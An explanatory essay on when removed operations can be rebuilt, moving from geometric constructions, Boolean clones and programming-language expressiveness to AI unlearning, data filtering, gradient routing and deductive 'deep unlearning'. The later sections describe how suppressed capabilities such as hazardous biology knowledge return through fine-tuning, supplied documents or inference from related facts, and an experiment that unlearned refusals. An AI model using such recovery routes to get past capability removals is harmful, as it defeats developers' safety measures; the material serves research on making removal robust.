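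What a geometer can construct without a compass depends on what is already drawn on the page. If two equally skilled geometers each have only a straightedge, one who starts with a circle and its marked centre can construct more than one who starts with a blank sheet. Inspecting their tools would not reveal this difference, and giving the second geometer such a circle would restore all the lost constructions. Euclid's construction needs no circle supplied in advance, but here lacking the circle is like lacking a material.

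Of these removals, only taking the marks off a ruler leaves no exact substitute, no matter how many steps are allowed or how skilled the geometer is. Only a new tool, or a figure that already contains the missing length, can help.

In 1600 it would have been hard to tell this kind of loss from the loss of a straightedge, because nobody had published a way to trisect a 60° angle with Euclid's tools or a way to do without the straightedge. Mohr later showed that a compass alone could replace the straightedge by giving the constructions. Wantzel proved that the trisection was impossible by finding a property shared by every construction with Euclid's tools, which the trisection would violate.

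## A general test for whether a removed operation can be rebuilt

Mohr's and Wantzel's proofs are specific to geometry. For operations on a finite set of values, such as the 0s and 1s in a computer chip, mathematicians have a general test for whether the remaining operations can rebuild a removed one.

### Reach as a closure

Write F for a set of primitives and cl(F) for its reach. Whatever the primitives are, reach has these properties:

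- Every primitive in F is also in cl(F), because the system can use it directly.
- More primitives never mean less reach. If G contains everything in F, then cl(G) contains everything in cl(F).
- cl(cl(F)) = cl(F). If a system can already build something, adding it to the list of primitives doesn't extend the reach.

Mathematicians call any operation with these properties a *closure operator*. Suppose g is a primitive in F, and F − g is the set that remains without it. Removing g leaves the reach unchanged exactly when g is in cl(F − g).

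To see why, suppose g is in cl(F − g). Then all of F is in cl(F − g), so cl(F) lies inside cl(cl(F − g)), which equals cl(F − g). Since F − g is a subset of F, cl(F − g) also lies inside cl(F), so the two are equal. If g isn't in cl(F − g), the system has lost at least g.

This saves a lot of work, because it is enough to rebuild g once, as Euclid did with copying a distance.

### Removing gates from a circuit

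A logic gate takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Together, these gates can produce any *Boolean function*, which is a table that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of inputs.

*On the complexity of the clone membership problem* (Jeřábek, 2019) describes the set of all functions that can be built from a set of gates as a *clone*. A clone includes the trivial functions that just pass on one of their inputs, and every function made by feeding the outputs of its members into each other.

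If a designer runs out of OR gates, the other two can replace them:

x OR y = NOT(NOT x AND NOT y).

An OR gate outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0, so three NOT gates and one AND gate can replace it. To convert a whole circuit, Jeřábek chooses one such replacement for each type of missing gate and substitutes it wherever that gate occurs, so a thousand OR gates become four thousand other gates.

Rebuilding an operation can take many more operations if the system can't store intermediate results. XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Without an XOR gate, it can be built as (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y), which uses each input twice. Consider a chain of twenty XORs, where each combines the previous result with a new input. A circuit needs 100 gates for this because it can send one gate's output to two places. A single formula has to repeat the whole previous result twice at every step,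 so the first input appears more than a million times.

A designer can also remove AND, because x AND y = NOT(NOT x OR NOT y). But removing both AND and OR leaves only NOT, which takes one input and so can't rebuild either of them. Each removal passes the test on its own, so anyone planning several has to test each one against the operations that remain after the earlier removals.

Removing NOT is different because no circuit of AND and OR gates can replace it, however large. Raising an input of AND or OR from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. The same is true of any circuit made from them, since a rise at the inputs can only cause rises further along. Functions with this property are called *monotone*, and NOT isn't monotone. Monotonicity is an invariant, like the power-of-two degree that rules out trisecting a 60° angle.

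### How one leftover gate can restore everything

Suppose the designer has AND, OR and the constants 0 and 1, which are wires whose value never changes. These are all monotone, so NOT is still out of reach. Now suppose that whoever removed NOT overlooked one other gate that isn't monotone. It can have any number of inputs. The designer can turn it into NOT:

1. Find a case where raising some of the gate's inputs lowers its output from 1 to 0. There must be one, or the gate would be monotone.
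2. Raise those inputs one at a time. At some point the output drops from 1 to 0 when a single input rises.
3. Use the constants to hold all the other inputs at the values they have at that point. The gate now outputs 1 when the free input is 0, and 0 when it is 1.

With NOT back, the designer can build every Boolean function again. A gate that outputs 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0 can replace NOT, because its output is NOT y when x is fixed at 1. Only 6 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs and 20 of the 256 functions of three inputs are monotone, and any of the others would undo the removal.

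NOT cannot be rebuilt without the constants. AND, OR and the gate in this example all output 0 when every input is 0, so any circuit made only from them does too, whereas NOT outputs 1 when its input is 0. Adding a wire that is always 1 makes it possible to build NOT, even though the wire does no computing.

Limiting the number of NOT gates doesn't much restrict what a circuit can compute either. *A Note on the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions in Boolean Formulas* (Morizumi, 2008) cites Andrey Markov's 1958 result that a circuit with unlimited AND and OR gates can compute any function of n inputs using log₂(n + 1) NOT gates, rounded up. That is 3 NOT gates for 7 inputs and 10 for 1,000.

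*The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations* (Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer, 2015) counts how many reversible gates, meaning gates whose outputs always determine their inputs, can each rebuild all the others. Of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits, 37,980 (94%) can do this, given some spare bits to work with. On four bits the share is 99.98%. These are the odds for a gate picked at random, but a designer who knows what to avoid can choose gates that cannot rebuild any of the removed ones.

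### Post's five classes

The logician Emil Post published a full list of the clones of Boolean functions in 1941. His completeness theorem follows from this list. It involves five classes of gates, none of which can build every Boolean function. A set of gates can build every Boolean function exactly when no single one of these classes contains the whole set.

| Class | Shared property | AND | OR | NOT | XOR | Constant 1 |
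|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-preserving | If all inputs are 0, the output is 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1-preserving | If all inputs are 1, the output is 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Monotone | Raising an input never lowers the output | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Self-dual | Flipping all the inputs flips the output | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Affine | Flipping a given input either always changes the output or never does | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

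AND and OR share three classes, so they can't build everything. AND and NOT share none, so they can.

AND, XOR and the constant 1 can also build everything, because no row has a "yes" for all three. But removing any one of them leaves a pair that shares a class. XOR and 1 are both affine, AND and 1 are both monotone, and AND and XOR are both 0-preserving. So two sets with the same reach can differ in which removals reduce it. Removing either AND or OR from the set of AND, OR and NOT leaves its reach unchanged, while removing any member of the set of AND, XOR and 1 reduces it. A NAND gate, which is AND followed by NOT, is outside all five classes, so a designer who keeps NAND can remove every other gate without losing any reach.

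The theorem also explains why the constants are useful. Neither 0 nor 1 is self-dual, 0 isn't 1-preserving, and 1 isn't 0-preserving. With both constants available, only the monotone and affine classes can still contain the whole set. AND isn't affine, so a set with both constants and AND needs only one gate that isn't monotone to be complete.

Post's list is possible because there are only two values. Brady (2022) points out in *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* that with three or more values there are uncountably many clones, so no list could include them all.

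### Every permanent loss has a proof

A general theorem covers any finite set of values, even without a list of clones. It uses *relations*. A relation is a collection of permitted rows of values, all the same length. A function *preserves* a relation if applying it position by position to permitted rows always gives another permitted row.

For example, let the permitted rows be (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the pairs in which the first value is no greater than the second. Applying AND to (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is permitted. Applying NOT to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which isn't. The functions that preserve this relation are exactly the monotone ones. Each of Post's other classes has its own relation. For the self-dual functions, the permitted rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

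Over a finite set of values, a removed function cannot be rebuilt exactly when it breaks some relation that all the remaining functions preserve. This theorem is known as Pol–Inv, short for "polymorphisms" and "invariants". Couceiro and Lehtonen (2009), in *Galois connection for sets of operations closed under permutation, cylindrification and composition*, credit it to Geiger (1968) and, independently, to Bodnarchuk, Kaluzhnin, Kotov and Romov (1969).

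One direction is easy. If every remaining function preserves a relation, so does anything built from them, so they can't build a function that breaks it. The other direction guarantees that such a relation exists whenever the loss is permanent. Brady gives a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the removed function f has k inputs. There are finitely many combinations of inputs, so one can write any k-input function as a finite row of outputs, one for each combination.
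2. Collect the rows for all the k-input functions that the remaining functions can build. This collection is a relation, and the remaining functions preserve it, because combining buildable functions gives another buildable function.
3. The collection includes the k functions that just pass on one of their inputs. Applying f to their rows gives the row for f itself.
4. If the remaining functions can't build f, its row isn't in the collection, so f breaks this relation.

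The only one-input functions that a designer can build from AND, OR, 0 and 1 are "always 0", "pass on the input" and "always 1". Their outputs for the inputs 0 and 1 are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These three pairs make up the monotone relation, so the proof constructs the relation without anyone having to supply it.

Pol–Inv can fail when there are infinitely many values. Suppose the values are the fractions, and the primitives are addition, multiplication and every constant fraction. These primitives build exactly the polynomials. The absolute value |x| isn't a polynomial, but for any finite list of inputs, some polynomial agrees with it on all of them. Checking whether a function preserves a relation involves only finitely many inputs at a time, so |x| preserves every relation that the primitives preserve. This means |x| can't be rebuilt from the primitives, but no relation of this kind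 can prove it. Couceiro and Lehtonen give the condition that rules out such cases. If, for every finite list of inputs, a function agrees with some buildable function on that list, then it must be buildable too.

The test can also be slow. For three values and two inputs there are 19,683 possible functions, and for three inputs there are about 7.6 trillion. Jeřábek reports that the general problem is complete for exponential time, which means that in the worst case no method can avoid an exponential amount of work. With only two values and the gates given as tables, it is far easier. (For some systems of access rights, no procedure can answer the corresponding question in every case.)

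### Within reach but too expensive

Removing an operation can make a task impractically slow even when the remaining operations can still do it. Suppose there are n workers and n jobs, and each worker can do some of the jobs. The task is to decide whether every worker can be given a different job that they can do. Letting a worker do more jobs never changes the answer from yes to no, so the function is monotone, and a circuit without NOT can compute it. One way is to check every possible assignment, but there are about 2.4 quintillion of them for 20 workers.

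With NOT gates, the number of gates needed grows only as a fixed power of n. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that without NOT gates the number grows faster than that. In *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (2025), Cavalar, Göös and colleagues proved that it grows exponentially, to at least about 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

NOT helps compute this function because a fast method can pass through intermediate steps that aren't monotone. No invariant rules out computing the function without NOT, and nothing in the problem statement suggests that NOT would help. Someone judging a removal by the final tasks alone could easily miss its effect.

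### Local rewrites and reorganised programs

Nearly all programming languages can compute the same functions, so in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991), Matthias Felleisen compared them by how much of a program has to change when a feature is removed.

Some missing features can be replaced with a local rewrite. If a language has no "repeat s until e", a programmer can write "s; while not e do s" instead. The same template works wherever the missing feature occurs, whatever s and e are, and the rest of the program stays the same. Felleisen calls such features *macro-expressible*.

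For other features, the programmer has to reorganise the whole program. One is assignment, which changes the value of a variable. Felleisen's example is a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. With assignment, the procedure can keep a private counter and add 1 to it each time. Without it, the programmer can still keep count by passing the current count into the procedure and getting the new count back along with the result, but every place that uses the procedure has to change.

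To prove that a feature has no template, Felleisen looks for two pieces of code that are interchangeable in the smaller language but not in the larger one. For example, in a language without assignment, calling a procedure f twice and ignoring the first answer has the same result as calling it once. With assignment, f can change itself during the first call so that the second never finishes. If assignment had a template, a programmer could use it to translate this program into the smaller language, and the two pieces of code would behave differently there. Assignment therefore has no template, because the two pieces are interchangeable in the smaller language. This method doesn't work for every feature, because some have no template even though adding them leaves all such pairs interchangeable.

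The ban on reorganising is essential to the definition. If programmers could change anything, they could store the entire original program as a number and write an interpreter to run it, so any language that can compute everything could express any feature.

Copying a distance with a collapsing compass and replacing an OR gate are both local rewrites. A template for replacing the straightedge would need a loop, because no fixed list of circles works for every pair of lines.

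An AI agent could lose either kind of feature. An agent that loses its calculator can do long multiplication whenever it would have used the calculator, without changing the rest of its plan. If it loses the file where it keeps notes between sessions, someone has to supply the notes at the start of every session, much as the programmer has to pass the count to every call.

### What carries over to AI systems

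The closure test needs a complete list of primitives, and it assumes that every step works. Neither is true of a language model.

There is no agreed list of a model's primitives. One could list the additions and multiplications a computer performs to run the model, but removing a capability leaves all of those in place. A list of facts and skills would be more useful, but researchers don't know how to extract a complete one from the weights.

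An incomplete list of the remaining primitives can still show that a removal has failed. If the listed primitives can rebuild g, the full set can too, because it includes them. If they can't, the removal may still have failed, because an unlisted primitive might supply what is missing, as a single overlooked gate can restore NOT.

A model's steps can also go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. A task that uses g ten times then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developer removes g and the model needs two steps to rebuild it, the same task takes twenty steps, and the chance of success falls to

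0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The removal passes the closure test because the model can rebuild g, but it still has an effect. The proof of the test fails here because being within reach violates the third property of a closure operator, that anything made entirely from things within reach is also within reach. If "within reach" means succeeding at least 90% of the time, a two-step result qualifies at just over 90%, but combining two such results succeeds only about 81% of the time and so does not qualify.

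Checking for errors makes success much more likely. If the model can recognise every failed step and retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25% of the time. All twenty steps then succeed about 95% of the time, with about one extra attempt on average. If the model can check only the final result, it must restart from the beginning after each failure, and must be allowed up to seven full attempts to reach 95%.

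An imperfect check helps less. If it catches four failures out of five and never rejects correct work, one retry per step raises the chance of success from 36% to about 79%. A model that cannot check its work can do each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least two of three are right is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Brady uses the same formula to show how a large majority gate can be made from small ones. For p = 0.95, the formula gives a 99.3% chance of success per step and about 86% for all twenty, with three times as many attempts.

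As models become more reliable, extra steps lower the success rate less. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 99% of the time and a twenty-step task 98%, so doubling the number of steps adds little protection.

Retries and majority votes only help if a model that fails once might succeed the next time. If the removal took away a fact that a step depends on, the model may get that step wrong on every attempt. It may also be unable to detect the error, since checking a step can require the same knowledge as doing it. An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, can reveal the error, but the model still has to get the missing fact from somewhere.

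## Whether a model has lost a capability or only stopped showing it

A model that no longer answers virology questions correctly may have lost the knowledge, or its developer may only have suppressed the knowledge, leaving it in the weights. The model may give the same wrong answers in either case, so an ordinary exam can't distinguish between the two.

The standard check is to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on a small amount of chosen text. A tester counts the training steps (adjustments of the weights) the model needs to regain the capability, and compares this with the number needed by a model that never learned the subject. If the first model needs far fewer, it had kept some of what it learned.

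Shilov and colleagues ran this check on small models trained on Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology from one with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on chosen topics. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, that model predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 350 steps to reach the same level, so RMU had left much of the biology in place.

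A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have learned the answers during the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and asking about others. For example, if the facts were strangers' birthdays, the tester would teach the model half of them again and then ask about the other half. The model can't work out one stranger's birthday from another's, so correct answers must come from what its weights already held. With the unlearning methods of the time, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

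If a model quickly recovers a capability with further training, this shows that some of it remained, but a slow recovery may only mean that the tester chose the wrong training text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to hide a memorised secret produced it again after one step of training on the secret itself, compared with two steps for the unedited model. Fifty steps of training on other text from the same field left the secret hidden. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless text can also bring back suppressed content, although some harmless text has no effect.

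These tests show whether a model would need to rebuild a capability, but not whether it could do so by itself, because the tester supplies new material.

### Why unlearning often only suppresses

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts unlearning into three levels. At the lowest, the model stops producing the material in response to ordinary questions. At the middle, the knowledge inside the model is weaker but still there. At the highest, called true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. The survey puts most methods that retrain an existing model at the lowest level.

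Suppose a toy model stores two attributes in a single number h, which is positive when an input has attribute A and negative when it has attribute B. Its output for A is max(0, h), and its output for B is max(0, −h). Setting h to zero would remove both A and B. Changing the B output to max(0, −h − 10) makes it zero for any ordinary input and leaves the A output unchanged. But h still encodes B, so removing the −10 restores the B output.

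*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this problem in a small model that compresses many features into fewer numbers. When two features, A and B, share a direction in the compressed version, a linear edit that removes one also removes the other. A developer who wants to remove B and keep A is then better off changing the model's output, which suppresses B without removing it.

Poor performance on the forgotten material is not good evidence of removal either. A common unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make chosen text less likely. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that gradient ascent and a gentler variant called NPO overshoot, pushing the model's predictions away from those of a model retrained without the text. A model that has never read a book can still guess many of its words, so a model that guesses far fewer has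 probably learned to avoid them.

### The same training in a different order

Even matching a retrained model is a problematic goal. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider methods that use only the material to be forgotten, such as gradient ascent. Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then refusals. Yu and colleagues show that the result of unlearning depends on the order of those stages, which these methods don't take into account.

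The reason is visible in a model with a single weight, θ, which it uses as its prediction. Suppose the model has to unlearn the answer y. Gradient ascent on the squared error moves the weight away from y at every step:

θ → θ + 2η(θ − y),

where η sets the size of the step. If two models start with slightly different weights, each step multiplies the difference between them by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05 that is 1.1, so a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Ordinary training would have multiplied it by 0.9 each time and brought the models together.

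Two models that learned the same data in different orders usually end up with slightly different weights. Once the two have drifted far enough apart, they can't both be close to the model retrained without the forgotten data. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear models with more weights than the data can determine.

No such proof exists for language models, so they ran an experiment. They took five models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals. (Removing refusals makes a model less safe, but they wanted to study the effect of the order.)

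The versions diverged within a few steps. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by 20 percentage points or more between versions.

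The order of learning also affected how much a model forgot. In another test, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in one of six orders. Yu and colleagues then unlearned one wording. Only that wording became unlikely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two.

The results don't cover methods that also train on the material to be kept, or methods that prepare for unlearning from the start. But *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports a similar effect with a different technique. The order of successive edits changes the outcome, and the change is larger when the edited concepts overlap.

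A calculator is different, because taking off the 4 key and then the 7 key leaves the same keys as taking them off in the other order. A developer can't assume that an unlearning method that removed a capability from one language model will remove it from another, even if both trained on the same data.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering avoids the difficulty, because a model can't suppress what it never learned. In the largest open test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data, and for the others they filtered out text about biology that someone might misuse.

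The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discards all the rest. The milder version uses a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

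O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities did not suffer.

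The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden topics. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the missing subject.

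Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder. The protection therefore lies in the extra work an attacker must do, and they note that a better attack than theirs might need less.

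They also tested the models with the missing information in the prompt. Another model wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and they asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Filtering had removed the facts from the weights but left the ability to read a passage and use it.

A filtered model can use a document to do things it can't do alone, even though its weights still lack the knowledge. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, and adding it to a filtered model gave better protection than either method alone. No combination worked when the researchers both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

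How much this matters depends on who has the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a dangerous paper can read it without the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the effect by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

Filtering doesn't work equally well for everything. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes knowledge better than it removes tendencies. Producing rude text takes no exact information, but a laboratory fact is precise and appears in only a few documents.

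O'Brien and colleagues filter whole documents, while Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens and found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its context window.

### Giving a subject its own weights

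A filter has to find the unwanted text, and it produces one model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced *gradient routing*, which keeps the text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it.

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure computes a *gradient* for each weight, which is the change that would most reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies some of the gradients by zero, depending on the text. The whole model still makes the prediction, but only the chosen weights are updated. After training, the developer deletes the chosen weights.

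Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to one position in its internal activity. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed them there. The researchers call this *absorption*. It can help developers remove a capability, because what the model learns from related text with no label may also end up mainly in the weights they plan to delete.

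Shilov and colleagues built on this with selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In their Wikipedia experiment, the model had 254 million weights, and they set aside a small part of each layer for biology. The training procedure treats text in three ways:

- For text labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the biology weights learn.
- For text labelled as something else, the biology weights are zero during the prediction and only the other weights learn. This prepares the model to work without them.
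- For text with no label, the whole model predicts and all the weights learn.

At the end of training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero. The SGTM model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover its biology ability, the same as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. Training with SGTM took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. But some of the resistance may reflect a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a mildly filtered model of the same general ability, the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

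To measure how much knowledge ends up outside the weights chosen for deletion, researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that relied on labels would have left all 144 million in the training data. The percentage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

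### GRAM

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the method to several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each subject to every layer of the model, beside a large core that is always on. Their main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four dual-use subjects (those with both helpful and harmful uses): virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, represented by the programming language Lisp. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject.

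1. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result. The core learns from it only half the time.
2. When the model reads general text, the core learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for any subjects the model shouldn't have.

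Four modules can be combined into sixteen versions of the model. Roland and colleagues compared five of these, the core alone and the core with each single module, with filtered models. They also tested the version with all four modules on, which did as well on virology as the version with only the virology module on.

A model's score is how far through its training a normal model must get to predict the same text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the normal one did 60% of the way through training. An earlier experiment used a small model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives the average scores. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted material.

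| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because predicting a children's story takes mostly the same abilities whatever the topic. Removal therefore shouldn't be judged against a score of zero. GRAM matched filtering both before and after fine-tuning. MaxEnt returned almost to normal after fine-tuning, so it had mostly suppressed the topics rather than removed them.

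In one story prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise outside. With the module for alien encounters on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. The story still made sense, but the model used a subject it could still write about to explain the noise.

The 800-million-parameter model gave much the same result. GRAM kept, removed and recovered about as much as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. GRAM produced all five versions in one training run, while filtering needed five. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data in a smaller model, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption.

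Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models scored further below normal models of the same size on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference. It recovered less partly because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. They say that even filtered models would partly recover with enough material.

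The scores are also relative. In their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. A wider gap therefore doesn't mean a larger model can do less, and its absolute ability is what matters for safety.

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues note that this strongly predicts how well a model does at practical tasks but may not give a complete picture, and they didn't test such tasks directly. The largest model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, for example to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

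The most basic limit is that it may be impossible to separate a subject from the knowledge around it. GRAM has a setting for how often the core learns from the special subjects, and Roland and colleagues varied it in the story experiment. When the core never learned from them, the kept topics scored 0.88 and the removed topics 0.69. When it always did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. At every setting they tried, better general knowledge came with worse removal.

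## Removing a fact that follows from other facts

Even after a developer completely erases a fact, a model may still be able to work it out if it keeps other facts that imply it. This is the closest AI counterpart of the compass theorem, because with facts and fixed rules of inference one can define exactly when something can be rebuilt. Euclid showed that a geometer can give up the rigid compass without losing any constructions, but a developer who wants to remove a fact needs to know what else to remove so that the model can't rebuild it. Logicians studied this problem long before language models existed.

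### Giving up a belief

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that Mount Fuji is a volcano, that it has a crater at the summit, and that volcanic activity forms craters. If the person gives up only the first belief, they can infer it again from the other two.

Logicians call giving up a belief *contraction*, and *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) developed the standard theory of it. Contracting a set of beliefs by a statement p should remove as little as possible while leaving a set that doesn't imply p. The method considers the largest subsets that don't imply p. Here there are two, because the person can keep either the belief about the summit or the one about how craters form, but not both. Someone who can't choose between the subsets keeps only what they share, which here is nothing.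 Contraction can't remove a truth of logic, because such a truth follows from any set of beliefs, even an empty one.

In *Kernel contraction* (1994), Sven Ove Hansson started instead with the sets of beliefs that imply p. A *kernel* for p is a set of beliefs that implies p but would stop implying it if any member were removed. "Mount Fuji is a volcano" has two kernels, the belief itself and the pair about craters. To give up p, the person has to drop at least one member of every kernel, because any kernel left whole still implies p. This is also enough, because if the remaining beliefs still implied p, some smallest set of them would imply it, and that set would be a kernel the person had missed.

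The effect of removing a belief also depends on whether a person holds it independently or only because other beliefs imply it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before that, they would have answered any question about the party and Smith in the same way. A language model's answers also don't show which facts it has stored and which it works out from others, so two models with identical exam results could react very differently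 to losing one fact.

Logicians argue most about what should happen when a belief comes back. In the 1985 theory, adding a belief again after removing it restores everything the person gave up along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. According to the theory, the reader should now believe in the son and the daughter again, because believing in the son also committed the reader to "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and the contraction leaves that statement in place. Applying contraction only to the beliefs that the reader holds independently, and not to everything that follows from them, avoids the problem.

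### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set much the same condition for language models. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), and use rules to derive some facts from others. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything the rules can derive from it in any number of steps. If a model knows the facts K and an unlearning method removes the facts U, the method has *deeply unlearned* the target k under the rules R when

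k ∉ Ω(K − U, R),

where Ω stands for the deductive closure. If the method removes the target but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is *superficial*.

In their example, the target is "Camila's child is Wyatt". The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier, that Xavier's wife is Camila and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. (It ignores stepchildren.) Suppose another rule turns "X's wife is Y" into "Y's husband is X". There are then three ways to reach the target:

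1. Recall it directly.
2. Combine "Camila's husband is Xavier" with "Wyatt's father is Xavier".
3. Use "Xavier's wife is Camila" to work out who Camila's husband is, and combine that with "Wyatt's father is Xavier".

A cut has to contain at least one fact from each derivation. The target counts as a derivation by itself, so every cut includes it. Adding "Wyatt's father is Xavier" to the cut breaks both of the other derivations, so two facts are enough. A developer who would rather keep that fact has to remove the marriage instead, which the model stores as two facts, Camila's husband and Xavier's wife. With the target, that cut has three facts.

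Both cuts are minimal, meaning that keeping any one fact in them would make the target derivable again. But one removes the model's knowledge of who Wyatt's father is, while the other removes its knowledge of a marriage, and logic gives no reason to prefer either cut.

The definition also depends on having every relevant rule, just as the closure test depends on a complete list of primitives.

### Why the best cut is hard to find

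The smallest cut is easy to see in a family of three, but finding it is hard in general, even when every derivation uses only two facts. If each fact is a dot and each derivation is a line joining the two facts it uses, a cut is a set of dots that touches every line. Finding the smallest such set is called the *vertex cover* problem. It is NP-hard, so every known method that solves all cases can take an impractically long time on large drawings.

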